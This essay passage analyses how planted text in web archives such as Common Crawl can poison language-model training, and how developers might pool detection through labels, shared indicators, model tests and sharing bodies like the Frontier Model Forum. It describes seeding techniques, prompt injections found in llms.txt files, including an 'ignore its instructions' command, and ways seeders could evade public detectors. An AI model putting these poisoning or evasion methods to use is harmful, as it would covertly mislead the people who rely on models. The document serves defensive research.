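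A rough check suggests that the Alliance's total is possible but close to the maximum. Grantable also lists grants that other foundations have reported making, including $500,000 from the Elbaz foundation in 2024. That was 34 percent of Common Crawl's revenue for the year, so at most 66 percent came from other sources. Grantable lists another $100,000 from Stanford in 2024, which would reduce the remainder to 59 percent. This may be the gift Common Crawl had already reported for 2023, since the two organizations could use different financial years. If it was a separate gift, the Alliance's total is possible only if the Alliance counted Stanford's or Elbaz's money as linked to AI or data brokers.

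Skrenta said in 2025 that AI donations were a small fraction of Common Crawl's needs, which is hard to reconcile with the organization's 2023 return. Anthropic and OpenAI together gave $500,000 that year, equal to 83 percent of its spending. His statement could still be true of 2025 if the budget had grown a great deal or if he was including the value of donated storage.

Common Crawl's 2023 return had to name everyone who gave $5,000 or more, and most companies that have used the archive, including Google and Meta, aren't on the list. Economists would call this free-riding, but there is little to object to, because Common Crawl exists to give its data away and an extra user takes nothing from the others.

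The donations are also weak evidence about whether developers free-ride on detection, because there is no sign that Common Crawl offers any. A November 2025 copy of its *Our Team* page listed twelve staff and volunteers, none with security in their title. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) listed the organization's priorities as better coverage of neglected languages, openness, and support for research. When The Atlantic asked him about requiring users to credit the sources of their data, he replied that policing its use was "not our job." He might not say the same about detecting planted text, but it would be a new kind of work for the organization.

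AI companies could pay for that work. Their donations already cover a large part of Common Crawl's budget, which gives them some of the power that Moore and Clayton saw in the banks. But if Common Crawl published the results, companies that had given nothing would benefit just as much, so donors, like the ten developers in the example, would be tempted to rely on others.

Skrenta says that no donor controls what Common Crawl collects, publishes or removes, and neither the 2023 return nor the Alliance's letter shows otherwise. But donors can influence an organization without giving orders if it avoids decisions that might cost it a third of its income. Such influence would matter more if AI companies paid for detection, because somebody would have to decide which pages count as planted. Some of the people who deliberately feed junk to crawlers are protesting against those companies, and a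 list of suspect pages that the companies had paid for could easily include their critics' pages.

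## What could developers pool, and at which step?

Evidence of a seeding campaign disappears as a page moves through the pipeline. The captured HTML usually shows where an article ends and its comments begin, what name each commenter used, and which sites the comments link to. Text extraction removes most of this. Deduplication can then delete the repeated copies that might have exposed a campaign, and if a language model rewrites the remaining text, the original wording is lost too. Developers who share the work therefore have the most evidence to examine in the early steps, though they could share something at every step.

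| Step | What developers could share | Who would do the work |
|---|---|---|
| The archive | Labels on pages and sites | Common Crawl, or anyone who uses its data |
| Before text extraction | Signs of known campaigns | The developer that finds one, and someone to check it |
| Extraction and filtering | Tools that handle comments separately | Researchers and open projects |
| The finished model | Tests for planted preferences | Researchers write them, each developer runs them |

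### Labels on the archive

Common Crawl could label suspicious pages before any developer downloads them. Three of its recent projects show that it can label and analyze web data on a large scale. It did not design any of them to find seeding, and none would protect a developer from it.

*Announcing GneissWeb Annotations* (2025) describes a table that Common Crawl built using public tools from IBM. Each row covers one page address and records whether the page meets the quality standard of GneissWeb, IBM's corpus, and how closely it resembles medical, educational, scientific or technical writing. A second table does the same for hosts, meaning whole site names such as blog.example.org. Users can combine these tables with Common Crawl's other indexes. Lindahl demonstrated the host index by listing Vatican sites with more than half their pages in languages other than English. If somebody labeled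 suspected seeding sites, a developer could exclude them with a similar query.

Common Crawl's *GneissWeb Annotations Examples* (2026) shows how crude a label for a whole host can be. Among ten prominent hosts classified as medical, Walmart's had the highest score, 0.88, possibly because it sells medicines. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention scored 0.69. A seeding label for a whole host could be just as misleading about a motoring blog with three planted comments. The GneissWeb labels also stop at a crawl from spring 2024, when the archive held at most a few pages from the Pravda network's English site.

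The second project could be more useful to someone looking for seeders. Common Crawl's *Web Graph Embeddings*, released in September 2026, gives each of 52.9 million hosts a list of 128 numbers that describes its position among the web's links. Training used no text. It repeatedly compared a real link with 50 random pairs of unlinked hosts and adjusted the numbers so that the real link scored higher. Hosts with similar connections ended up close together, and tightly linked spam networks formed what Common Crawl calls "dense knots."

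A developer that knew of ten sites in a propaganda network could list their nearest neighbors and check those by hand. It could also train a classifier on known examples and run it on all 52.9 million hosts. This takes little computing power, since training the embeddings took about an hour on four high-end AI chips.

Common Crawl left hosts with fewer than eight links out of the dataset, which removed 81 percent of hosts but under 3 percent of links. Many new seeding sites would be among the hosts removed, although CCBot also collects fewer pages from poorly linked sites. Comments on other people's pages are a bigger problem, because a few planted comments barely change a blog's position in the link graph. Innocent sites can also form tightly linked groups. USA Today's entry in the News/Media Alliance's letter lists well over a hundred local newspaper sites, which may link heavily to one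 another. Common Crawl calls the dataset experimental, and nobody seems to have tested it on a known seeding campaign.

The third project examined llms.txt, a file in which site owners can describe their site to language models. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* reports that staff added the file's address to the crawl for millions of hosts and retrieved 584,107 non-empty files. Locating these files in the archive took one query and cost about 30 cents.

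Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* gives the full results of a staff search for prompt injections, which are instructions aimed at an AI model that reads the page. Staff read all ten files that appeared to contain an attempt to override the model's existing instructions. Four were genuine: a security researcher's labeled trap, two protests, and a "training policy" with a command for the model to ignore its instructions and fetch another address. The other six were false alarms, such as technical articles explaining the codes that chatbots use. Another 102 files contained promotional instructions, such as to always recommend a particular business.

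The search used a fixed set of phrases, and Common Crawl says it does not know what share of injections the search found. Google also searched Common Crawl for prompt injections and reported an "overwhelming number of false positive detections," many of them in research papers. Planted opinions would be harder to find than injections, because a comment that praises Citroëns contains no instructions or telltale phrases.

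The same analysis looked for files built from shared templates. Staff removed each file's title, summary and link list, blanked out addresses and numbers, and looked for exact matches in what remained. They found that 68.3 percent of the files came from templates. This method would catch a seeder who filled thousands of pages from one template. But the largest group, with 118,002 files, came from the website builder Wix, so a match does not prove bad intent. Translated templates also formed separate groups for each language, and the method would miss a seeder who wrote every page afresh.

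### Why labels work better than deletion

PPC Land quotes Skrenta as saying of the archive's file format, "You can't delete anything from it." Common Crawl's index records each page's exact position inside a much larger file, so removing a page would shift everything after it and make the index wrong. Common Crawl could rebuild the file and the index, but developers who had already downloaded the old file would still have the page.

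A label sits in a separate table, so Common Crawl could correct a mistake without changing the archive. Developers could also apply a new label to snapshots they downloaded years ago. One developer might drop the labeled pages, while another might give them less weight. A researcher who studies propaganda could use the label to find them.

The label should apply to a particular capture of a page rather than to its address, because a page that was clean in March may contain a planted comment in April. Somebody also has to label the old snapshots. In late 2019, Common Crawl added a field to mark pages that its crawler had cut short, and it lists the field's absence from the indexes for earlier crawls as a known error.

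The main weakness of labels is that developers can ignore them, and Common Crawl's opt-out registry has the same weakness. Common Crawl (2025) began publishing the registry because many of its users didn't know which site owners had sent it legal requests. According to Tobitt, the registry names publishers such as the BBC and the Guardian, and one entry from the News/Media Alliance covers more than 900 news sites.

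The News/Media Alliance complains that the registry is one of 27 links at the bottom of Common Crawl's home page, and that nothing there warns against using the listed publishers' content. It wants the registry to include such a warning, along with contact details for buying a license. Without an enforced rule, a developer who has read the registry can still download an old snapshot and train on a listed publisher's articles.

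A list also has to be easy for software to read. The list of domains that the Alliance asked Common Crawl to add includes northjersey.com three times, a few single pages among the whole sites, and "all" of the Boston Globe's mobile apps. A person can work out what the publishers meant, but someone would have to clean up the list before a filter could use it.

Developers may pay more attention to a signal they have agreed to read. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, reports that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans in late October to support a new way for publishers to opt out of training. Labels for planted text could spread without such a promise if the builders of popular datasets applied them. For example, if Hugging Face used them for the next version of FineWeb, every developer that started from that version would benefit without doing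 anything, but would also inherit any mistakes.

### Following one indicator

Developers could also share indicators, pieces of evidence that identify a campaign. An indicator might be a domain, an account name, a text fingerprint or a pattern of links.

Suppose developer A samples comments from the November crawl and notices that many of those praising Citroëns link to the same obscure car-advice site. It searches the crawl's WAT files, which list the links on each page, and finds the site's address on 4,000 pages of unrelated websites. Almost none of those pages had the link in earlier captures. Developer A now has an indicator made up of the domain and the dates when the links appeared.

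It could still be wrong. Perhaps the site published a popular article and thousands of people shared it. Somebody other than A should therefore read a random sample of the pages and look for signs of coordination, such as accounts that post the same claims on many sites within minutes. Suppose the reviewer reads 300 pages and finds coordinated posting on all of them. If 1 percent of the pages were innocent, the chance of drawing 300 with no innocent page would be

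0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the true error rate is probably below 1 percent. That could still mean up to 40 innocent pages among the 4,000.

Developer A then sends the others a short record with the domain, the dates, the number of pages and the reviewer's findings. The record reveals little about how A filters its corpus. If the seeder sees it, they can buy a new domain within minutes, but they can't change the comments that CCBot has already captured.

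Before building a corpus, Developer B searches for the domain in the November crawl and in pages from its own crawler. It has to search before extracting the text, because many extraction tools keep a link's words but drop its address. B finds 600 pages from its own crawler that A never had. When B can tell which part of a page is the planted comment, it deletes only that part. It then reports the 600 pages, and any mistakes it found, to the group.

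Developer C finished training last month. It is too late for C to use the record to clean the corpus, but the record can help C decide what to test the model for.

This worked because the seeder included a link. The sample comments that Graf and colleagues published contain questions and claims but no links. Developers would have to rely on account names, timing and wording to detect comments like those. Account names are easy to change, and many archived pages don't reliably show when someone posted a comment.

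### What shared lists have achieved elsewhere

Computer security companies already sell lists of indicators, known as threat intelligence feeds. *A different cup of TI?* compared the feeds of two leading vendors. Both claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5 to 4.0 percent of the indicators for those groups overlapped. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, one vendor listed it about a month after the other.

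*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites this low overlap as a sign that paid feeds add little coverage. But if two feeds hardly overlap, almost everything in the second is missing from the first. Low overlap doesn't show whether that extra material is worth having, but the study's own results suggest that some of it is, since free research published by large security vendors added 29.6 percentage points of coverage to what other free sources provided.

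Overlap can also help developers estimate how much they are all missing. Suppose two developers each list 1,000 seeding domains and 30 domains appear on both lists. If each developer finds domains independently of the other, and all domains are equally easy to find, the estimated total is

1,000 × 1,000 / 30 ≈ 33,000.

Together the two lists contain 1,970 domains, about 6 percent of that total. The estimate would be far too high if one developer had searched only Arabic pages and the other only English pages, because their lists would barely overlap even if each had found nearly everything in its language.

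Low overlap makes checking harder. In this example, 1,940 domains each have a report from only one developer, so a rule requiring two independent reports would discard 98 percent of the combined list. Without that rule, every developer has to trust the others' work.

Adding more feeds also has drawbacks. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) cites research showing that security teams use an average of 7.7 providers, and other work in which the volume of indicators produced more false alarms than staff could handle. In *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019), Li, Dunn and colleagues also found significant limitations in using existing feeds for their stated purpose. Unlike these security teams, developers don't need to respond within minutes, so they can check an indicator before the next training run.

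Social media platforms offer a closer parallel. In 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to build a shared database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of terrorist images and videos. When one company adds a hash, the others can look for the same file without needing a copy of it. Each company decides for itself whether a match breaks its rules.

This works best when people keep uploading the same file. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, users cropped and re-edited the video, and the companies added more than 800 visually distinct versions to the database. Those versions all came from one recording, but seeded text need not have an original.

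### Why fingerprints miss fresh text

An ordinary hash changes completely if a seeder alters one letter. FineWeb's near-duplicate check, MinHash, tolerates small edits but not a full rewrite. If two documents share only a fifth of their five-word runs, the chance that it matches them is

1 − (1 − 0.2⁸)¹⁴ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 28,000. Two versions that a language model writes separately from the same instructions may share even less. With Poison Fountain, which writes new text for every request, a hash of one page would recognize later copies of that page but not the next page the service produces.

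Looser settings would catch more rewrites but also match more innocent pages on the same subject. Developers could instead share a description of the claim, such as "Citroëns are more reliable than Renaults," but a filter for that claim would also remove pages by Citroën owners who sincerely believe it.

Developers also destroy fingerprints themselves when they have a language model rephrase their documents, so they should compare fingerprints before that step.

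Rules about format have the same problem. Graf and colleagues tested planted text in three formats. A simple shared rule could remove the most obvious one, which labeled its lines as a chat between a user and an assistant. But in pretrained models, unlabeled text shifted preferences almost as much. The unlabeled text lost its effect in the two largest models after further training on chat and safety examples, so a rule against chat labels might still push seeders toward a weaker method.

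Addresses are a more dependable way to identify seeded text than wording. A seeder can generate a million new texts for very little money, but has to pay for each new domain and wait for other sites to link to it before CCBot crawls much of it. This advantage disappears when the seeder posts on other people's sites.

### Tools and tests

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the pipeline. Any developer could make them alone, but building the tools once and sharing them would be cheaper.

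First, developers could share a tool that separates comments from the rest of the page during text extraction. Each developer could then delete the comments or filter them more strictly. This would deal directly with the Citroën comment. If the tool recognized 90 percent of comment sections, a seeder posting at random would need ten times as many comments to get the same number into a corpus. But a seeder who could download the tool would post only in the comment sections it missed.

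Deleting every comment would also remove text that developers want. The DCLM classifier, for instance, favors pages that resemble user-written explanations on a Reddit forum.

The second proposal is to give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. This needs only a label on each page, which Common Crawl could add for all developers. But it would penalize a small blog with open comments even if nobody had abused them, and a seeder with software that creates accounts could post on sites that require them instead.

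The third is to compare captures of the same page over time and treat newly added comments as riskier. Comments normally appear after the article does, so this check would flag almost every active discussion. CCBot also returns to some pages rarely or never, and a comment planted before the first capture wouldn't look new. The comparison would be more useful across many sites at once. Similar new comments about Citroëns on 4,000 unrelated sites in the same month would deserve a look, even though a single one would not. Common Crawl is well placed to search for such patterns because it holds all the snapshots.

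Graf and colleagues also suggest action before the crawl. A few platforms, including WordPress, run a large share of the comment sections the researchers found. If those platforms limited how fast people could post or required accounts by default, every developer would benefit, including those that never use Common Crawl.

After training, developers could share tests of the finished model. Graf and colleagues give a model a question and two answers that are identical except that the company names are swapped, then record which answer gets the higher probability. A clean model should choose each company about half the time. Developer C could run this test for Citroën and Renault without revealing anything about its training text.

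This kind of test works only if someone already suspects a particular subject, and detecting small effects takes many questions. A developer would need roughly 1,500 independent comparisons to distinguish the 2.6-point shift that remained in Graf and colleagues' largest model from chance.

Seeders can download public tests and tools too. A public seeding detector would help them more than today's public filters do, because it would show them which comments looked planted. Developers could publish the general method and keep some test cases private. Groups that train models in less common languages may need shared tools most, since Graf and colleagues think a seeder could more easily supply a large share of the available text in those languages.

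### Who decides what goes on a shared list?

Suppose ten developers keep separate lists, and each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly dropping a particular lawful site. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten drop it is 1 in 10²⁰. If they share one list with the same error rate, the chance is 1 in 100. The average number of developers that drop the site is the same either way, but a single mistake in the shared list can remove it from all ten models. Real lists are not independent, since many developers already copy the same school blocklist.

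A shared list can easily remove legitimate sites by mistake. For example, a rule aimed at the Pravda network that matched the word *Pravda* would also remove established Ukrainian and Slovak newspapers. A shared list also gives people a new way to harm a competitor, since someone could cover a rival's website with obviously fake comments and then report it. Entries should therefore identify the planted text wherever possible, and name a whole site only when there is good evidence that its owner is involved.

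Few publishers will complain about being on Common Crawl's opt-out registry, because they ask to join it. A seeding list would include sites against their will, and some would object or sue. The developer that reports a site therefore shouldn't also decide whether to list it, since that developer may compete with the site's owner or want to silence a critic. Common Crawl could host the list, and its terms, as the News/Media Alliance quotes them, already let it remove any content at any time "for any reason." But that clause gives site owners no right to a hearing, and a nonprofit with about 18 people would struggle to judge disputes in dozens of languages.

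Site owners would need notice of an entry to contest it. That notice could alert a seeder, but the risk is lower than in most security work because the captured evidence stays in the archive. An honest owner might also delete the planted comments and close the gap that let them in. Appeals would have to be quick, since a site that wins after a training run has finished will still be missing from that model's training data. Developers could treat a disputed entry as a warning until somebody has reviewed it, each deciding for itself how to respond.

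Each entry should also cover only captures between two dates, because domains change hands and a hacked site may be clean a month later. The new owner of a seeder's old domain can then start with a clean record while the old pages stay marked. Extending an entry to later crawls should require new evidence.

Political pressure is harder to manage. A government that wanted to keep an opposition newspaper out of AI models would currently have to persuade each developer separately, but if developers shared a list, it could focus on whoever runs that list. TildeOpen's developers chose which domains to remove using EU sanctions, which at least gave them a public legal standard. Developers elsewhere may not accept European sanctions, and their own governments may have very different lists. The group could limit itself to evidence of hidden coordination, such as one operator running hundreds of accounts,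 and refuse to judge whether the claims are true. The shared list would then omit openly run propaganda sites, which each developer would have to deal with under its own policy.

Publishing the list would let journalists and site owners spot entries added for political reasons, but it would also tell seeders which of their sites had been found. The group could publish each entry a few months after adding it, with the reason for the listing and the name of whoever requested it. A wrongly listed site might be left out of a training run in the meantime unless the group had privately told its owner when it was listed.

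## What do AI developers share today, and what holds them back?

Six large AI developers already have a private channel they could use to warn one another about planted training text. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit that works on the risks of the industry's most advanced models. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about those risks, and the Forum lists data poisoning as an example of what they may share.

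### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information. The last column of the table is an interpretation, not part of the agreement.

| Category | Examples the Forum gives | What might count in a seeding case |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), adversarial inputs, data poisoning | A method of planting text that works |
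| Threats | Threat actors, attack vectors, cyber-threat indicators | The domains or accounts behind a campaign |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons or cyberattacks, model autonomy | Nothing |

The agreement also restricts how members may use the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted uses, among them improving defenses against attacks such as data poisoning, "for safety and security purposes only," and building threat intelligence, including profiles of attackers.

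It is less clear which seeding campaigns would qualify. The Forum calls the agreement's scope "deliberately narrow" and ties it to the most serious risks of advanced AI. Text planted to make a model comply with dangerous requests would easily qualify. The Citroën comments arguably interfere with a model's "intended functionality," which the agreement mentions, but few people would call them a serious risk to public safety. Propaganda falls somewhere in between, and the Forum's published descriptions don't make clear whether the agreement covers it.

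The Frontier Model Forum has said little about what its members exchange. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the channel to develop guidance and test datasets for prompts that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The update says that members shared "the covered information above," a list that includes data poisoning, so some of it may have concerned poisoned text, but none of the specific examples does. The Forum's May brief credits the sharing with concrete improvements at member firms but doesn't describe any.

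None of these accounts shows developers exchanging indicators of seeded pretraining text, such as domains or account names. Developers may still have done so, since the channel is confidential. Its best-known use became public through a news report based on unnamed sources.

### Why copying brought rivals together

That report concerned distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but most object when a competitor does it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

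On April 6, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three American rivals had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a national security research institute in Washington, describes the same news as an announcement of plans, so it is unclear how much the companies had shared by then.

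The companies had good reasons to cooperate. Each could see its own losses because the copying happened on its own servers, where logs recorded how many requests each account sent. The damage to business was also easy to imagine because, as FDD points out, many of the Chinese models in question are cheaper than the American ones or free to run.

The companies also faced the same adversaries, none of which belonged to the group. The NSA, CISA and FBI later named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and said they had drawn on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the agencies, the six deliberately spread their requests across several providers so that no single provider could detect the whole operation. One provider's list of suspicious accounts could therefore help another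 recognize the part of the campaign aimed at it.

Seeding campaigns spread out too, so pooling evidence should help in much the same way. But the harm is far harder to see. A seeder never opens an account with the developer, so the developer's logs hold no record like the 16 million exchanges Anthropic could count. The planted text arrives in an archive among billions of other pages. If a model later favors Citroëns, the people it advises are harmed first, and they probably won't notice.

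Seeders are also a much more varied group than the distillers. The Pravda network comes closest to a common adversary, since its pages can reach every developer that crawls the web. Protesters who feed junk to crawlers could be another, because many of them object to AI companies in general. But a carmaker that plants comments might be a customer of the companies that would have to report it. Several of the Forum's members also sell advertising, and they may disagree about when aggressive marketing becomes seeding.

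Cooperation on seeding should carry less legal risk than cooperation on distillation. FDD warns that sharing evidence of distillation could get companies into legal trouble if they exchange large amounts of user data or information that they use to set prices. A list of public web pages need not contain either. The three companies shared information about distillation anyway, which suggests that legal doubts alone do not explain why there is no visible exchange about seeding. Weak incentives, including the free-riding problem, probably matter more. However, this is only one case, and it developed slowly. The cooperation became public more than a year after allegations against DeepSeek surfaced in early 2025.

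### Proposals for wider sharing

The US government plans to create an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. The White House's AI Action Plan called for the center in July 2025, with the Department of Homeland Security in charge. Companies in industries such as finance, water and healthcare already exchange warnings about cyberattacks through similar centers.

Progress on a center for sharing AI security information has been slow. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, described the center as a "pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date. He said the government did not want to duplicate something private companies might already have. By November the White House had set up an AI task force, but Geller (2026), in *As the White House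 touts its AI task force*, found CISA missing from public discussions of it, so it is unclear who would push the center forward. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says that the task force met on November 12 and discussed standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but adopted no rule.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the center's stated purpose is to promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence." That could include planted training text, though the description doesn't mention it. Andersen's remarks and the existing centers suggest a focus on attacks on computer systems, especially those of critical industries. A water company, for example, needs to know that someone is using AI to break into its network, but has little use for a list of web pages to leave out of a training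 corpus.

Some people in the industry would rather build on existing channels for sharing information. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own center, makes that case in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee in June that strengthening trusted channels would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He has an interest in that conclusion, since the Forum runs one of those channels.

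The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would be open to a much broader group. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an alliance of more than 120 technology organizations, led by NVIDIA, proposed SAFE as a draft on August 4 and wanted the wider community's help with it. SAFE would take confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses and analyze them without assigning blame. It would then publish tests, detection rules and other guidance for anyone to use, and no single company would control the findings.

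SAFE's draft principles do not name training data, but they cover "supply chain dependencies," which in the ordinary sense include a corpus made from Common Crawl. However, NVIDIA presented SAFE as a response to incidents involving AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Such incidents happen at a particular time and place, whereas a planted comment may sit in an archive for years before anyone trains on it. SAFE's backers would have to decide whether finding 4,000 suspicious comments counts as an incident, a near miss or neither.

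Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion center, where government and companies would combine what they know about dangerous uses of AI. She lists similar ideas from several research institutes, including one for a "federal fusion point for AI risk information." None of these proposals is a working institution. Hersman is concerned about people who might use powerful models to develop biological weapons, for instance, and about classified intelligence that companies cannot currently see. Her center is not meant to address seeding, which is almost the reverse problem because the seeder wants to change the model and leaves the evidence on public web pages.

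Hersman's article also says that damaged trust between the government and AI companies would be an obstacle for any government-run center. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks. Companies may hesitate to bring their problems to an agency that could use them as grounds for action. The Frontier Model Forum's brief similarly says that companies will share less if joining a sharing group can trigger a duty to report to regulators.

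The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch an AI safety standards organization, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It could set rules for checking training text, but it might not share evidence about particular seeding campaigns.

### What the law allows

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and AI companies say they are unsure where the limits lie. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break the law. According to FDD, the agencies made an exception for information that could reveal important business details or affect prices, and this has left AI companies cautious. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control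 law.

Lawyers disagree about how seriously antitrust law hinders cooperation between AI developers. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a proposed bill that would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that AI companies have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection.

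Part of that debate concerns agreements much more ambitious than sharing a list. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors how the law should treat competitors who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Such an agreement directly affects what customers can buy, unlike a warning that a certain domain appears in thousands of planted comments.

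The antitrust risk would be greater if all members promised to drop every site on the list. A publisher that sells licenses for AI training could then claim that its customers had organized a boycott. That claim would be harder to support if each developer received the evidence and decided for itself.

A separate law gives companies more explicit protection when they share warnings about cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the Act lets private companies share threat information with the government and with one another. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) says the Act shields companies that do so from antitrust liability, lawsuits and disclosure under freedom of information requests.

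That protection is unstable because the Act expired in September 2025 and Congress has since revived it only for short periods, with another lapse in early 2026. It is due to expire again on December 11, 2026. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

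Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long extension of the cyber information-sharing law. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. A government-backed list of propaganda sites would raise the same dispute.

The uncertainty seems to have done only modest damage so far. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in how much the companies share. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. That could matter a good deal for AI developers, since a group devoted to defending against seeding would be new.

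Even a permanent extension might not help with seeding. Daniel thinks the Act's definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, though he would like Congress to update them for threats such as distillation. Seeding fits the definitions less well, because the Act covers unauthorized efforts to harm information systems or the data in them and excludes actions that the First Amendment protects. Someone who posts a comment praising Citroëns has not broken into anything, and the comment may be lawful speech even if they have posted it a thousand times. A developer could make a better argument that the Act covers text designed to make a model produce nonsense or ignore its safeguards, but it would be unwise to rely on the Act for ordinary opinions.

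### Secrecy and the risk of naming a site

A developer that reports a planted page usually reveals that it has a copy of the page. Large companies have both competitive and legal reasons to avoid revealing this. If a developer reported a planted comment under a newspaper article, the newspaper might treat the report as evidence that the developer had collected the article without permission.

If the page is also in Common Crawl, the developer can partly avoid this problem by looking up the archived copy and reporting that instead, which reveals only that it searched a public archive. It would still have to decide what to do about pages that only its own crawler had found.

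A developer that wrongly names a business as a seeder also risks a defamation suit, because the business might lose readers or customers. Keeping the list of suspected seeders private would reduce the damage but would not remove the risk, particularly if several large companies acted on the list. It is safer for the developer to report only what it observed, such as 4,000 unrelated sites carrying identical claims with links to one domain, without saying who paid for them.

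Some organizations have named those they believe responsible despite the risk of a lawsuit. CheckFirst and DFRLab publish research on the Pravda network, and Anthropic publicly accused three competitors of copying its models. But Anthropic had its own account records, and it could say the laboratories had broken its terms of service. A developer that found planted comments would often have only a suspicious pattern in public text, and the seeder would not have agreed to any of its terms.

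### Who is left out

The Frontier Model Forum says it began with its own members because they are at the frontier of AI development and work most directly on solutions to the risks in the agreement. Starting there makes sense for jailbreaks of the most powerful models, but less sense for seeding, where dataset builders do much of the relevant work. Hugging Face, the Allen Institute and NVIDIA all produce corpora from Common Crawl that other developers reuse, but neither they nor Common Crawl itself is a member.

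The Forum says it wants to include more organizations, starting with other frontier AI companies. xAI would be an obvious candidate, since the American agencies list its Grok models among the targets of distillation. The Forum also plans to distribute safety tools more widely. Dataset builders could benefit from those tools but might not see the evidence behind them.

Open-data projects would have trouble using confidential evidence even if the Forum admitted them. They publish their filters so that others can check and reproduce their work. A project that removed pages using a secret list would have to publish the list or leave an unexplained step in its pipeline. SAFE's plan to publish detection rules suits these projects better, but seeders could read the rules too.

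The Forum describes sharing as a two-way exchange that depends on trust. A small developer with a handful of engineers may have little to offer in return and nobody to attend the meetings. It may still train on the same snapshots that OpenAI or Meta used, with much less money to examine them.

Developers working in less common languages may need shared evidence most, but they could also contribute more than their size suggests. TildeOpen's developers, for example, have already filtered out the Pravda network's domains. Developers who already work in Latvian or Slovak are more likely to recognize a fake local news site than a group of six American companies, even though the group can hire people who read those languages.

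Chinese laboratories are the least likely to be admitted. Meituan, for example, uses Common Crawl too, so it has as much reason as any American developer to want planted text removed. But the most visible cooperation in the Forum is directed against Chinese laboratories, and American companies are already unsure what export controls let them share. They might also worry that evidence about a campaign linked to the Chinese state, such as the Glassbridge network, would reach the people running it. Excluding these laboratories also leaves people outside China exposed to the effects of seeding, because they can run many of the laboratories' models for free.

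## Does reliance on one source favor attackers or defenders?

As things stand, a common source probably helps attackers more. A seeder benefits automatically because every developer who downloads a snapshot also downloads the planted text. Defenders benefit only if somebody searches the archive and warns the others before they train. But developers could be worse off without Common Crawl. Seeders could still reach each developer's own crawler through the same web pages, and nobody would have a common record to search.

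Computer security experts had a similar dispute about Windows in the 2000s, and much of it applies here.

### The monoculture argument

A monoculture is a field planted with a single variety of crop, so one disease can wipe it all out. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the idea to personal computers, nearly all of which ran Windows. A trade group that had long criticized Microsoft's dominance published the paper, though it said the seven experts who wrote it had reached their conclusions independently.

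They argued that spare computers protect against random faults but not against a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, because the worm will also infect a backup machine with the same flaw. Only a mixture of different systems limits the damage. Bradner (2004) estimated that if an organization used ten operating systems with no code in common, a flaw in one would endanger only about 10 percent of its machines.

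Models trained on the same archive share a weakness, like computers with the same flaw, because a claim planted in the archive can reach all of them. Someone who doubts one chatbot's advice about Citroëns may ask another and get the same planted claim, which would look like confirmation.

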